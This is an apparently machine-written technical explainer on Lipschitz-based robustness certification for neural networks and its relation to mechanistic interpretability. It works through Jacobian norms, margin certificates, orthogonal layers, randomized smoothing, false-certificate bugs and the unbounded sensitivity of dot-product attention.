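# Lipschitz Certification and Mechanistic Interpretability: What Input-Output Sensitivity Shows About Neural Networks

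## What do robustness and interpretability researchers each measure in a neural network?

Lipschitz certification is a family of methods for proving that no sufficiently small change to a neural network's input will change its prediction. The proof relies on a bound on the network's sensitivity, which is how far its output can move when its input moves a given distance. Mechanistic interpretability studies how a network arrives at its outputs. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) describes it as work on internal mechanisms in relation to behaviour. Interpretability researchers also use sensitivities, but to explain outputs. If a small change to an internal quantity changes the output, that quantity probably helps produce it. Robustness and interpretability researchers both start from the Jacobian, a matrix of derivatives, but use different parts of it.

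The robustness problem comes from adversarial examples, which *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) defines as inputs with small but intentionally worst-case perturbations that make a model give a wrong answer with high confidence. These perturbations take little computation to find, but *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) points out that random perturbations rarely cause such errors unless they are large. A network can therefore pass many tests with random noise and still fail when someone deliberately searches for a perturbation that causes an error.

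### The Jacobian, worked through on a small matrix

A neural network is a chain of simple functions: $f(x) = f_K(\dots f_2(f_1(x)))$. A typical layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds a constant vector and applies a fixed nonlinearity, often ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. A layer's outputs are called its activations. In a classifier, the last layer gives one score per class, and the network predicts the class with the highest score.

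The Jacobian $J(x)$ of a function $f$ has one row per output and one column per input, and each entry is the rate at which that output changes as that input changes. For a small step $\delta$, $f(x+\delta) \approx f(x) + J(x)\delta$. The function can be the whole network or part of it, such as the layers from 5 to 20. By the chain rule, the Jacobian of a sequence of layers is the product of the Jacobians of the individual layers.

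Suppose a network with two inputs and two outputs has, at some input, the Jacobian

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0 \\ 4 & 5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

A unit step along the first input moves the output by $(3,4)$, and a unit step along the second moves it by $(0,5)$. Both movements have length 5. The diagonal step $(1,1)/\sqrt{2}$ moves the output by $(3,9)/\sqrt{2}$, which has length $\sqrt{45} \approx 6.71$, the largest of any unit step. The opposite diagonal, $(1,-1)/\sqrt{2}$, gives the smallest movement, $\sqrt{5} \approx 2.24$. The lengths $\sqrt{45}$ and $\sqrt{5}$ are the singular values of $A$, and the two diagonals are its singular directions. Both can be computed from $A^\top A$, whose eigenvectors are the diagonals and whose eigenvalues, 45 and 5, are the squared singular values.

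The largest singular value, 6.71, is the spectral norm. The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, $\sqrt{9+16+25} = \sqrt{50} \approx 7.07$, which equals the square root of the sum of the squared singular values, $\sqrt{45+5}$. Dividing the Frobenius norm by the square root of the number of inputs gives the root-mean-square stretch of a step in a random direction, which is 5 here. This scaled norm describes a typical step, whereas the spectral norm describes the worst one. The difference is slight with two inputs but can be very large with hundreds of pixels.

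### Local, global and average sensitivity

A Jacobian describes an infinitesimal neighbourhood of one input. The Lipschitz constant extends the idea to steps of any size: it is the smallest $L$ for which

$$\|f(u)-f(v)\| \le L\,\|u-v\|$$

holds for every pair of inputs $u$ and $v$. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, call the condition global when it covers the function's whole domain. A local constant covers only a region, usually a ball around one input. On a region without gaps or dents, the constant equals the largest spectral norm that the Jacobian reaches anywhere in it.

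The toy network $f(x) = A\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$, with the matrix $A$ from above, illustrates the differences. ReLU sets any negative input to zero, which zeroes the matching column of $A$ in the Jacobian, so this network has four possible Jacobians.

| First input | Second input | Jacobian | Spectral norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| positive | positive | $A$ | 6.71 |
| positive | negative | first column of $A$ only | 5 |
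| negative | positive | second column of $A$ only | 5 |
| negative | negative | all zeros | 0 |

The global Lipschitz constant is 6.71. At the input $(1,-1)$ the spectral norm is 5, which is also the local constant on any ball around that input with a radius up to 1. A ball of radius 1.5 reaches into the region where both inputs are positive, so its local constant is 6.71. If inputs fall equally often in the four regions, the average spectral norm is about 4.18, while the average Jacobian is $A/2$, which has spectral norm 3.35. All of these are correct measurements of the same network's sensitivity, so readers can't interpret a figure for "the sensitivity" unless the paper says which one it reports.

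A confident prediction cannot replace any of these measurements. *Augmentation-Guided Adversarial Training via Local Stability-Based Sample Selection* (2026) contains a theorem that, for any chosen thresholds, some classifier has a large gap between its top two scores at an input, a tiny loss there, and a local Lipschitz constant above the threshold around that input. The theorem only asserts that such classifiers exist, but it means that one cannot infer stability from confidence alone.

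Computing the exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard and infeasible for real networks, so researchers usually multiply the layers' constants together instead. A linear layer's constant is the spectral norm of its weight matrix, and ReLU's is 1. The product is a valid upper bound because composed layers can't stretch a distance by more than the product of their constants. The bound is often very loose, though, because the direction one layer stretches most may not be the direction the next layer stretches most.

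Khromov and Singh (2023), in *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, measured how much the layer product overestimates a network's sensitivity. They trained a small ReLU classifier on two-dimensional data, where a million sample points cover the input space densely. The largest Jacobian norm was 144.2 across those points and 135.8 across the training points, while the layer product was 389.1. For ResNet50, a 50-layer image classifier, the layer product exceeded the largest norm on sampled images by about 40 orders of magnitude. They conclude that the largest sampled norm tracks the network's real behaviour far better than the layer product does, which seems right. However, it can't prove an upper bound on sensitivity, because a sample may miss the input where the network is steepest.

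### Features, circuits and the residual stream

Interpretability researchers use the term "feature" for a property of the input that the network represents internally, such as "this text is in French". The term has no fully satisfactory definition. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) consider three definitions and tentatively settle on properties that a sufficiently large network would reliably represent with a dedicated neuron. They model features as directions in activation space, so that the activation vector is a sum of feature directions, each scaled by how strongly its feature is present.

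Superposition is the storage of more features than a layer has dimensions. A space has only as many mutually perpendicular directions as dimensions, so some feature directions overlap, and a readout along one direction picks up false activation from others, called interference. In the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues, five features that are each absent 90% of the time form a pentagon in two dimensions. When the features are usually present, the network represents only the two most important. Overlap does little harm when features are rare because they are seldom active at the same time.

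Researchers mostly try to undo superposition with sparse autoencoders (SAEs). An SAE is a second network trained to rewrite a layer's activations as a combination of a few entries, called latents, from a large dictionary of directions. Researchers hope that each latent is a feature, but *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that an SAE can split one feature into several latents while still scoring well, and that SAEs whose directions barely move from their random starting points score close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations.

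A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections said to carry out a particular behaviour. The word first referred to connections between features. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) traces how later work extended it to connections between components such as attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between words. The standard way to check a circuit is ablation, which means knocking out parts of the model. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) counts a circuit as a faithful explanation of a task if the model keeps its behaviour on a dataset for that task when researchers ablate everything outside the circuit.

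Transformers, the architecture behind language models, also have a residual stream, which is a vector at each token position (roughly, each word) that every layer reads from and adds to. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel because it does no processing itself and all layers exchange information through it. Much interpretability work on language models examines what a residual-stream vector contains at a given layer.

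### Where the two uses of the derivative part

Someone certifying a classifier needs a single bound on its sensitivity that holds throughout a region. In the toy network, that bound is 6.71. The certifier combines it with the margin, the gap between the top two scores, to get a radius within which the prediction can't change. This calculation doesn't use the diagonal direction that produced the bound.

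An interpretability researcher usually asks first which direction of change in the input, or in a hidden activation, moves the output, and what that change means. The answer typically comes from one input. *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (2025), for instance, uses a variant of the Jacobian to decompose a language model's next-token prediction on a particular prompt. The toy network shows the risk of relying on a single input. At $(1,-1)$ the second column of the Jacobian is zero, so small changes to the second input don't affect the output. The Jacobian there doesn't show that, at a point just over a distance of 1 away, the second input matters as much as the first.

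Averaging over many inputs is the other common choice. The Jacobian lens (J-lens), introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, turns a hidden activation into a ranked list of words using a Jacobian averaged over token positions and a thousand prompts. It uses an average because a single prompt's Jacobian mixes the model's general disposition to voice a concept with the model's particular use of that concept in that prompt. The researchers varied the number of prompts and other settings and found that their qualitative results were stable. This checks the method, but it doesn't measure how far one activation could move before its list of words changed, which interpretability papers seldom measure.

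The functions being measured also differ. Certification concerns the function from the input, usually pixels, to the class scores, while the J-lens concerns the function from the residual stream at one layer to the residual stream at the last. A bound on one of these functions doesn't transfer to the other. Relating pixels to a hidden feature also requires a bound on the layers before it, and relating the feature to the prediction requires a bound on the layers after it. Results from the two fields that both mention "the Jacobian" may therefore concern different matrices, so the first thing to check is the input and output of each one.

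### A common origin in 2013

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) studied both robustness and interpretability in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They examined what hidden units represent, reported adversarial examples and bounded the sensitivity of each layer.

They began with units. The practice at the time was to interpret a hidden unit by collecting the images that activate it most. They did the same for random directions, that is, random weighted mixtures of units, in a handwritten-digit classifier and in AlexNet, a well-known image classifier of 2012. The top images for a random direction looked as alike as the top images for a single unit. They concluded that meaning resides in the space of activations rather than in individual units. The evidence is rows of pictures judged by eye, so it shows that single units are nothing special under this test and doesn't establish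 that every direction is a feature. Still, it fits the later view of features as directions. (It is weaker evidence for superposition, because, as Shi and colleagues note, neurons also respond to several features when perpendicular feature directions are merely rotated away from the neuron axes.)

They then used optimisation to search for the smallest perturbation that would change a prediction, and found a nearly invisible one for every image they tried. On handwritten digits with pixel values between 0 and 1, adversarial changes averaging about 0.06 per pixel reduced accuracy to zero. Random noise of size 1, about sixteen times larger, made the digits hardly readable, yet the classifier still got about half of them right. Part of that gap comes from geometry. With 784 pixels and ten scores, the Jacobian has at most ten nonzero singular values, so to first order the root-mean-square change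 in the scores from a random step is at most about 11% of the change from the worst step of the same length.

The perturbations also carried over to other networks, including, at a lower rate, networks trained on entirely separate data.

To explain this instability, "Intriguing properties of neural networks" gives an upper bound on how much each layer of AlexNet can stretch the distance between two inputs. The eight bounds range from 2.75 to 11, and their product is roughly 790,000, excluding the normalisation layers. The abstract calls the learned mappings "fairly discontinuous", but a function with a finite Lipschitz constant is continuous, so "very steep in places" would be more accurate. The paper notes that small enough bounds guarantee that no adversarial examples exist, but large bounds don't prove that they do. It suggests penalising the layer bounds during training, an idea that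 later work adopted.

Brau and colleagues credit Battista Biggio and coauthors, who treated the weakness as a computer security problem, with independently showing that an attacker can evade trained classifiers by making small changes to their inputs.

Szegedy and his coauthors presented the meaning of units and the instability of networks under small input changes as separate properties. They didn't ask whether the directions a network stretches most are also meaningful. Over the following decade, robustness researchers built attacks, defences and certificates, while interpretability researchers visualised features and traced circuits.

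Stephen Casper, then a doctoral student at MIT working on adversaries and interpretability (Filan, 2023), argued early on for reuniting the fields in a 2023 forum post, "EIS IX: Interpretability and Adversaries". He called the two fields inseparable and gave four reasons. Techniques that make networks more robust tend to make them easier to interpret, and vice versa. Interpretability tools can guide the design of attacks, which tests whether the tools have found anything real. Successful attacks reveal something about the network. Both approaches could also help find harmful behaviour that ordinary inputs rarely trigger.

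Casper then asked whether adversarial perturbations exploit accidental faults or real, predictive features that people can't see, and he mostly favoured features. His best evidence was an experiment by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues, who perturbed images towards a wrong class, labelled them with that class, and trained new networks on the result. The labels look wrong to a person, yet the new networks did surprisingly well on ordinary images. If Casper is right, some of what a vision network uses has no description that a human would find natural, which is a problem for interpretability that relies on human intuition. He was more cautious about the link between robustness and interpretability, granting that both might be side effects of regularisation, which means restraining a network during training.

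Superposition has since become a rival explanation. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) attributes adversarial examples to interference between overlapping features, and *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) shows that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability, but not whether it is necessary. Casper had doubted an earlier version of this idea, partly because a network that has to learn more features may give an attacker more to exploit, whether or not the features overlap. His own evidence for joining the fields came from attacks and from adversarial training, which is training on inputs perturbed to raise the loss. Adversarial training improves robustness but proves no bound on sensitivity, so his evidence does not show whether such a bound makes a network easier to understand.

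## How does a limit on sensitivity become a robustness certificate?

A Lipschitz constant limits how far a classifier's vector of scores can move for a given change in input. A certificate needs a limit on how much the gap between the highest score and each of the others can shrink. The second limit follows easily from the first, and most of the difficulty is in finding a constant small enough to be useful. Distances here are Euclidean, with pixel values between 0 and 1.

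### The margin certificate

Let $F$ be the function from inputs to scores, with Lipschitz constant $L$. Let $y$ be the predicted class at $x$ and $j$ any other class. The gap between their scores is $(e_y - e_j)^\top F(x)$, where $e_y$ has a 1 in position $y$ and zeros elsewhere. The vector $e_y - e_j$ has length $\sqrt{2}$, so by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality a perturbation $\delta$ changes the gap by at most

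$$\sqrt{2}\,\|F(x+\delta)-F(x)\| \le \sqrt{2}\,L\,\|\delta\|.$$

Every gap at $x$ is at least as large as the margin $M(x)$. No rival can therefore catch up while

$$\|\delta\| < \frac{M(x)}{\sqrt{2}\,L}.$$

The right-hand side is the certified radius. The factor $\sqrt{2}$ covers the worst case, in which the top class's score falls and a competing class's score rises by the same amount. Once $L$ is known, computing the radius takes a single run of the network.

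The certificate proves only that a prediction is stable, so a confident but wrong prediction can also have a large radius. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs for which the prediction is both correct and certified at a chosen radius.

Brau and colleagues show why the margin means little without the constant. They compared two networks on one image from CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small colour photographs in ten classes. A standard ResNet-56 had a margin of 10.2, yet its prediction changed at a distance of about 0.07, so the margin fell at an average rate of roughly 146 per unit of distance. A network with a Lipschitz constant of 1 had a certified radius of about 0.24 on the same image, although its margin, calculated from the formula, was only about 0.34.

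For the toy network $f(x) = A\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ from the previous section, the formula can certify a radius much smaller than the true one. At the input $(1,-1)$ the scores are 3 and 4, so the margin is 1 and the certified radius is $1/(\sqrt{2}\times 6.71) \approx 0.105$, but the nearest tie is at distance 1. Part of the shortfall comes from bounding all the scores together. The gap between these two scores is $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) + 5\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)$, which has Lipschitz constant $\sqrt{26} \approx 5.10$, and using that constant raises the radius to 0.196. The rest comes from using a global constant. Within distance 1 of this input the second coordinate never becomes positive, so the gap changes at a rate of at most 1, and a local bound gives the exact radius.

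### Why exact constants are out of reach

The layer product from the previous section comes from applying the Lipschitz condition one layer at a time. For two layers $f$ and $g$,

$$\|g(f(u))-g(f(v))\| \le L_g\,\|f(u)-f(v)\| \le L_g L_f\,\|u-v\|,$$

and the same step extends to deeper networks. Two diagonal matrices show how loose the product can be. The layers $\mathrm{diag}(10,\,0.1)$ and $\mathrm{diag}(0.1,\,10)$ each have spectral norm 10, so the bound is 100. Their product is the identity matrix, which has norm 1. The second layer shrinks the coordinate that the first one stretches. (Composition scores, which interpretability researchers use to find connected components, measure how well such directions line up.)

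Computing the exact constant instead is hard even for very simple networks. In *Convex Networks Remain Hard to Certify*, Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana (2026) studied networks of the form $\sum_r \mathrm{ReLU}(a_r^\top x)$, which have one hidden layer and output weights all equal to 1. The gradient at $x$ is the sum of the vectors $a_r$ of the units active at $x$, and the Lipschitz constant is the length of the longest sum of any subset of the vectors $a_r$. With $n$ units there are $2^n$ subsets. They proved that deciding whether the constant reaches a given threshold is NP-complete, even though these networks are convex and their minima are therefore easy to find. For a fixed input dimension, all the activation patterns can be listed in polynomial time, but the exponent grows with the dimension, so the method is not feasible for images.

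Verifying robustness at a single input is also hard. Guy Katz and colleagues proved that complete verification of ReLU networks, which must either prove robustness at an input or produce a counterexample, is NP-complete. These are worst-case results, and they leave two practical options: accept an approximate answer for an ordinary network, or build a network whose simple bound is already tight.

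### Local bounds by relaxation

Verifiers for ordinary networks compute a set that contains every output the network can produce for inputs in a region, and possibly some it cannot. If the predicted class has the highest score everywhere in that set, the prediction is the same for every input in the region.

Interval bound propagation, the version that needs the least computation, carries a lower and an upper limit for each unit through the network. For example, if $g(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) - x/2$ and $x$ is between $-1$ and 1, the first term lies in $[0, 1]$ and $x/2$ lies in $[-0.5, 0.5]$, so interval arithmetic puts $g$ in $[-0.5, 1.5]$. The true range is $[0, 0.5]$, because $g(x) = |x|/2$. The computed interval is too wide because interval arithmetic lets the two terms vary independently, although both depend on $x$.

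Linear relaxation, used in the CROWN family of verifiers, keeps the dependence on $x$. It encloses each ReLU between two straight lines. If the input $z$ to a ReLU ranges from $l < 0$ to $u > 0$, then

$$\alpha z \;\le\; \mathrm{ReLU}(z) \;\le\; \frac{u(z-l)}{u-l}$$

for any slope $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. In the example the upper line is $(x+1)/2$, and subtracting $x/2$ leaves exactly 0.5. Choosing $\alpha = 1/2$ for the lower line leaves exactly 0. The relaxation recovers the true range here. In deep networks the gaps between the lines accumulate, and the choice of slopes matters a great deal.

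The same limits also tighten Lipschitz constants. If a unit's input stays negative throughout a region, the unit is off there and contributes nothing to the Jacobian. If its input stays positive, the unit is linear there. Only units whose limits straddle zero remain uncertain. In the toy network, the limits around $(1,-1)$ show that the second unit is off throughout the ball of radius 1, which made the exact certificate possible. But the calculation has to be redone for every input and radius, whereas a global constant is computed once.

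### Building networks with a constant of 1

The other option is to design the layers so that the product bound is small and close to the network's true Lipschitz constant. Designers usually give every layer a Lipschitz constant of 1, which makes the network 1-Lipschitz. Orthogonal weight matrices, for which $W^\top W = I$, suit this purpose because all their singular values are 1, so they preserve the length of every vector. A product of orthogonal matrices also preserves length, and therefore attains its product bound in every direction.

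Brau and colleagues sort the constructions by where the constraint enters. Moustapha Cisse and colleagues' Parseval networks put it in the training loss, as a penalty proportional to $\|W^\top W - I\|_F^2$, which is zero only when $W$ is orthogonal. With a suitable step size, one gradient step on this penalty replaces each singular value $s$ with $s(3-s^2)/2$. Starting from 0.5, four steps give 0.69, 0.87, 0.98 and 0.999. But during training there is time for only a few steps, and the classification loss keeps moving the weights away from orthogonality, so the matrices end up only nearly orthogonal. A soft penalty like this doesn't guarantee a Lipschitz constant of 1, so a certificate still requires a bound on the norms of the trained weights.

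In reparameterisation, the optimiser adjusts unconstrained parameters, and a fixed map turns them into weights that obey the limit. Spectral normalization, due to Takeru Miyato and colleagues, divides a matrix by its spectral norm. This caps the largest singular value at 1 but lets the others be much smaller. Applied to the two diagonal layers above, it gives $\mathrm{diag}(1,\,0.01)$ and $\mathrm{diag}(0.01,\,1)$. The bound is now 1, but the product has norm 0.01 because the layers are still misaligned, so the bound is still too large by a factor of 100.

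Maps that produce orthogonal matrices avoid this. Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, use

$$W = I - 2V(V^\top V)^{-1}V^\top,$$

where $V$ is a free matrix with fewer columns than rows. $W$ reverses every vector in the space that the columns of $V$ span and leaves perpendicular vectors alone, so it preserves lengths exactly. For convolutions, which slide one small grid of weights across an image, they apply the formula separately at each spatial frequency. Several earlier maps rely on a truncated series or an iterative approximation, and Lai and colleagues warn that the resulting layers can exceed a constant of 1. Their own formula needs no such approximation, although it can't produce every orthogonal matrix.

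Manifold optimisation starts with orthogonal weight matrices and changes the training step so that they move only along the curved surface of orthogonal matrices. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) first removes the part of the gradient that points off this surface. It then multiplies the current weights by the exponential of a skew-symmetric matrix, one that equals minus its own transpose. Such an exponential is always orthogonal, so the weights stay orthogonal. The exact exponential takes a lot of computation, but large models are trained with small steps, so a few terms of the power series are usually enough. Resetting each matrix to the nearest orthogonal one at the end of every epoch removes the accumulated error.

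Convolutions don't fit this scheme. Hu and colleagues prove that a single-channel convolution with wraparound edges preserves all distances only if its grid has exactly one nonzero entry, equal to 1 or $-1$, which means it can only shift the image and possibly flip its sign. LipNeXt therefore mixes neighbouring positions through fixed shifts of some channels and learns orthogonal matrices that it applies across channels. It borrows other ideas from transformers but omits attention, which in its standard form has no finite global Lipschitz constant.

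### Margins and activations

A 1-Lipschitz network trained with an ordinary loss can have margins close to zero, so its certificates are valid but their radii are too small to be useful. An unconstrained network can enlarge its margins by scaling up all its scores, but this raises $L$ by the same factor and leaves the certified radius unchanged. When $L$ is fixed, a larger margin gives a larger certified radius.

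One common loss subtracts $\sqrt{2}L\varepsilon$ from the correct class's score before computing the cross-entropy, so the correct class has to lead by enough to certify radius $\varepsilon$. GloRo, a method by Klas Leino and colleagues, instead adds an "abstain" class whose score is the runner-up's score plus $\sqrt{2}L\varepsilon$. The network certifies an input exactly when the abstain class doesn't have the highest score.

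Lai and colleagues prove that limiting a network's Lipschitz constant limits how well it can fit large margins to many points at once. Their logit annealing loss therefore gives less weight to examples whose margins are already large. On CIFAR-100, a harder benchmark with 100 classes, the median certified radius was 0.284 with this loss, 0.275 with an earlier loss that rewards large margins directly, and 0.258 with cross-entropy.

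Activations also affect how much of the permitted sensitivity a network can use. The certificate divides by $L$ whether or not the margin ever changes that fast. If the layers shrink the gradient, the margin grows more slowly than it could as inputs move away from the decision boundary, and the radius understates the true distance. ReLU's gradient is zero wherever its output is zero. MaxMin, which sorts pairs of activations, only rearranges numbers and so preserves the gradient's length. GroupSort extends it to larger groups. Norm-constrained stacks of ReLU layers can't represent the absolute value function without shrinking the gradient. However, Davide Murari and colleagues have shown that 1-Lipschitz ReLU networks with residual connections can approximate any scalar 1-Lipschitz function on a bounded, closed set, so the limitation is specific to stacks without those connections.

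### Randomized smoothing is a Lipschitz bound too

Randomized smoothing works with any classifier, whatever its architecture. It adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ to many copies of the input, runs the classifier on each, and returns the most common answer. The averaging itself imposes a Lipschitz bound, so the method doesn't need to bound the layer norms.

Let $f(x)$ be 1 if the original classifier chooses a given class and 0 otherwise, and let $\hat f(x) = \mathbb{E}[f(x+\sigma z)]$ be the probability of that choice under the noise, where $z$ is a standard normal vector. The slope of $\hat f$ in a unit direction $u$ is

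$$\frac{1}{\sigma}\,\mathbb{E}\big[f(x+\sigma z)\;u^\top z\big].$$

Suppose $\hat f(x) = p$. Among all functions with values between 0 and 1 and average $p$, this expectation is largest for the one that equals 1 where $u^\top z$ exceeds some threshold and 0 elsewhere. The expectation is then $\phi(\Psi^{-1}(p))$, where $\phi$ is the normal density and $\Psi$ the cumulative normal distribution. The slope of $\hat f$ at $x$ is therefore at most $\phi(\Psi^{-1}(p))/\sigma$. Since $\Psi^{-1}$ has slope $1/\phi(\Psi^{-1}(p))$ at $p$, the density cancels by the chain rule, and $\Psi^{-1}(\hat f(x))$ has a Lipschitz constant of at most $1/\sigma$ for any original classifier.

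The margin argument now applies on the new scale. Each transformed score changes at a rate of at most $1/\sigma$, so the gap between two of them changes at a rate of at most $2/\sigma$. With top-two probabilities $p_A$ and $p_B$, the radius is

$$\frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Psi^{-1}(p_A)-\Psi^{-1}(p_B)\right).$$

For $\sigma = 0.5$ and probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the certified radius is about 0.64. More noise lowers the Lipschitz constant but makes the images harder to classify, which brings the probabilities closer together.

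These probabilities can't be computed exactly for a deep network, so the method estimates them by sampling. According to Hu and colleagues, certifying one image takes thousands to tens of thousands of runs, and researchers typically accept up to a 0.1% chance of a false certificate. Newer variants need less computation. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports a speed-up of nearly ten times over standard smoothing, with higher certified accuracy, by propagating the noise through a linear approximation of the model. In every case, the certificate applies to the smoothed classifier. An interpretability researcher who analyzes the original network is studying a different function, which may be as fragile as before.

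### How much researchers can certify

The usual benchmark radius for Lipschitz networks is 36/255, or about 0.14. A perturbation of that length could change one colour value by 36 of the 255 brightness steps. Spread evenly over the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image, it would change each by about two-thirds of a step. The table gives results for LipNeXt and for BRONet, the network of Lai and colleagues. ImageNet is a much larger benchmark than CIFAR-10, with 1,000 classes.

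| Network | Data and radius | Accuracy without perturbation | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| BRONet | CIFAR-10, 36/255 | 81.6% | 70.6% |
| LipNeXt | CIFAR-10, 36/255 | 85.0% | 73.2% |
| BRONet, extra generated images | CIFAR-10, 36/255 | 87.2% | 78.3% |
| LipNeXt, extra generated images | CIFAR-10, 36/255 | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| BRONet | ImageNet, 36/255 | 49.3% | 37.6% |
| LipNeXt | ImageNet, 36/255 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
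| LipNeXt | ImageNet, 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% |

Size and data account for much of LipNeXt's lead. With 64 million parameters, close to BRONet's 68 million, it certifies 71.2% on CIFAR-10 without extra images, less than a percentage point more than BRONet. The 81.7% figure comes from a network with 512 million parameters, and the better ImageNet results come from one with 2 billion. The continued rise in certified accuracy with size is still progress, because earlier Lipschitz networks soon stopped improving as they grew. Certified accuracy also falls quickly as the radius increases, and at 108/255 the best LipNeXt model certifies 55.8% of CIFAR-10.

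Smoothing remains competitive on ImageNet. The certification method in *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) runs 9 to 12 times faster than smoothing pipelines that remove the noise with diffusion models, but those pipelines certify more images.

The best empirical robustness on CIFAR-10 that Brau and colleagues cite is 74%, from adversarial training on 300 million generated images. This isn't directly comparable with LipNeXt's 81.7%, because the two results use different limits on the perturbation. The empirical benchmark limits the change to each colour value, usually to 8/255. Changing every value by that much gives a perturbation with a Euclidean length of about 1.74, twelve times the radius at which LipNeXt reaches 81.7%. The 74% is also the share of images classified correctly under known attacks, which a stronger attack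 could lower.

In *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) certified and attacked the same network, a classifier of handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, at the same radius of 0.3. They certified 95.74% of its predictions, while attacks failed to change about 97.5%. The true share of robust predictions lies between the two, so the certificate missed at most 1.7 points. This is a good result for a network trained to have a small Lipschitz constant on an easy task, and a standard network would not come close to it.

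### When a certificate is false

If the estimate of $L$ is too small, the certified radius is too large. Power iteration, the most common way to compute a spectral norm, can cause this error. It starts from a random vector, multiplies it repeatedly by $W^\top W$, and measures how much $W$ stretches the result. $W$ stretches no vector by more than its spectral norm, so the estimate approaches the norm from below. For the matrix $A$ of the toy network, whose norm is 6.708, starting from $(1,0)$ gives 5 and then 6.672. Starting from $(1,-1)$ gives 2.236 at every step, because that vector is itself a singular vector of $A$.

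Gram iteration approaches the spectral norm from above. It repeatedly replaces the matrix $W$ with $W^\top W$, takes the Frobenius norm, and undoes the squaring with square roots. Each result is an upper bound because the Frobenius norm is never smaller than the spectral norm, and the bounds tighten because repeated squaring makes the largest singular value dominate. For $A$, the successive bounds are 7.071, 6.729 and 6.708.

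Tobler and colleagues found worse problems in GloRo's published certifier. One was a bug in the code for power iteration. They trained an ordinary digit classifier, then repeatedly halved the weights of its second-to-last layer and doubled those of the last. This leaves the network's function essentially unchanged, but the certifier computed tiny Lipschitz constants. It reported that 98.42% of the 10,000 test images were correctly classified and certified at radius 1.58. They found adversarial examples within that radius for 8,682 of the certified images. A second bug made the program certify any input whose scores were all equal, at any radius, although a tie has no margin. Rounding errors also produced constants of zero for networks with very small weights.

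They responded with a certifier that uses Gram iteration and exact fractions, and they proved its code correct with the program verifier Dafny. On the digit model from the comparison above, it certified only 0.02 percentage points fewer predictions than GloRo's code. But it took hours rather than minutes to compute tight bounds for a CIFAR-10 model.

The proof covers the certifier's arithmetic but assumes that the network computes with exact real numbers, when in practice it rounds. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, showed that this rounding can make even the verified certifier wrong. On normally trained models, he found false certificates only at radii between about $4\times10^{-8}$ and $2\times10^{-6}$, and a search at the standard radii found none. He then added a bias of a million to each unit in a digit classifier's last hidden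 layer and cancelled it in the output layer. This leaves the Lipschitz constants and nearly all the margins unchanged in exact arithmetic, but it causes large rounding errors in 32-bit arithmetic. The certifier accepted 9,549 test images at radius 0.3, and for 24 of them Murray found a nearby image that the network classified differently. After making the same change to a CIFAR-10 model, he found 370 false certificates.

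A larger Lipschitz constant can't fix this, because a rounded function can jump by a fixed amount between inputs that are arbitrarily close together. Murray instead keeps the idealised network's constant and separately bounds how much rounding can change the scores anywhere in the ball. The margin must then exceed both effects. On dense networks, this stricter check reduced certified accuracy only slightly, except on CIFAR-10, where the loss was larger but measurements from a higher-precision run recovered most of it. LipNeXt is a different architecture trained in a 16-bit format, and Brau and colleagues caution that whether its constant is valid depends on the arithmetic of the whole pipeline.

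## Can transformers be given a useful Lipschitz bound?

The certified networks of the previous section classify images, and LipNeXt omits attention. Most mechanistic interpretability concerns transformers, which rely heavily on attention. A redesigned transformer can have a finite Lipschitz bound. So far, though, language models trained on internet text have reached a small bound only with poor accuracy, and the accurate ones have had bounds too large to certify anything.

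### Why dot-product attention has no global bound

An attention head takes one vector per token and returns, at each position, a weighted average of transformed vectors from all positions. For tokens $x_1,\dots,x_n$, the output at position $i$ is

$$f_i(X) = \sum_j P_{ij}\,V x_j, \qquad P_{ij} = \frac{\exp(x_i^\top A x_j)}{\sum_k \exp(x_i^\top A x_k)},$$

where $A$ and $V$ are learned matrices. The products $x_i^\top A x_j$ are the attention scores, and softmax, the function on the right, turns them into positive weights that sum to 1.

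Each token $x_j$ enters this formula twice, once in the score and once as a vector being averaged. A small change in $x_i$ changes the score of token $j$ in proportion to $x_j$, and the resulting change in weight moves the output in proportion to $x_j$ again. The derivative can therefore grow with the square of the inputs. *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih, 2020) used this to prove that dot-product attention has no global Lipschitz constant. In the paper's simplest case, each token is a single number, $V = 1$ and $A = a$. When $x_i = 0$, the derivative $\partial f_i / \partial x_i$ is $a\,\mathrm{Var}(x) + 1/n$, where $\mathrm{Var}(x)$ is the variance of the tokens.

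If three tokens have values 0, $R$ and $-R$, and $a = 1$, the first token attends equally to all three, so its output is 0. The derivative of that output with respect to the first token's value is $(1+2R^2)/3$, which is 1 for $R = 1$, 67 for $R = 10$ and 6,667 for $R = 100$. Because $R$ can be arbitrarily large, the derivative is unbounded.

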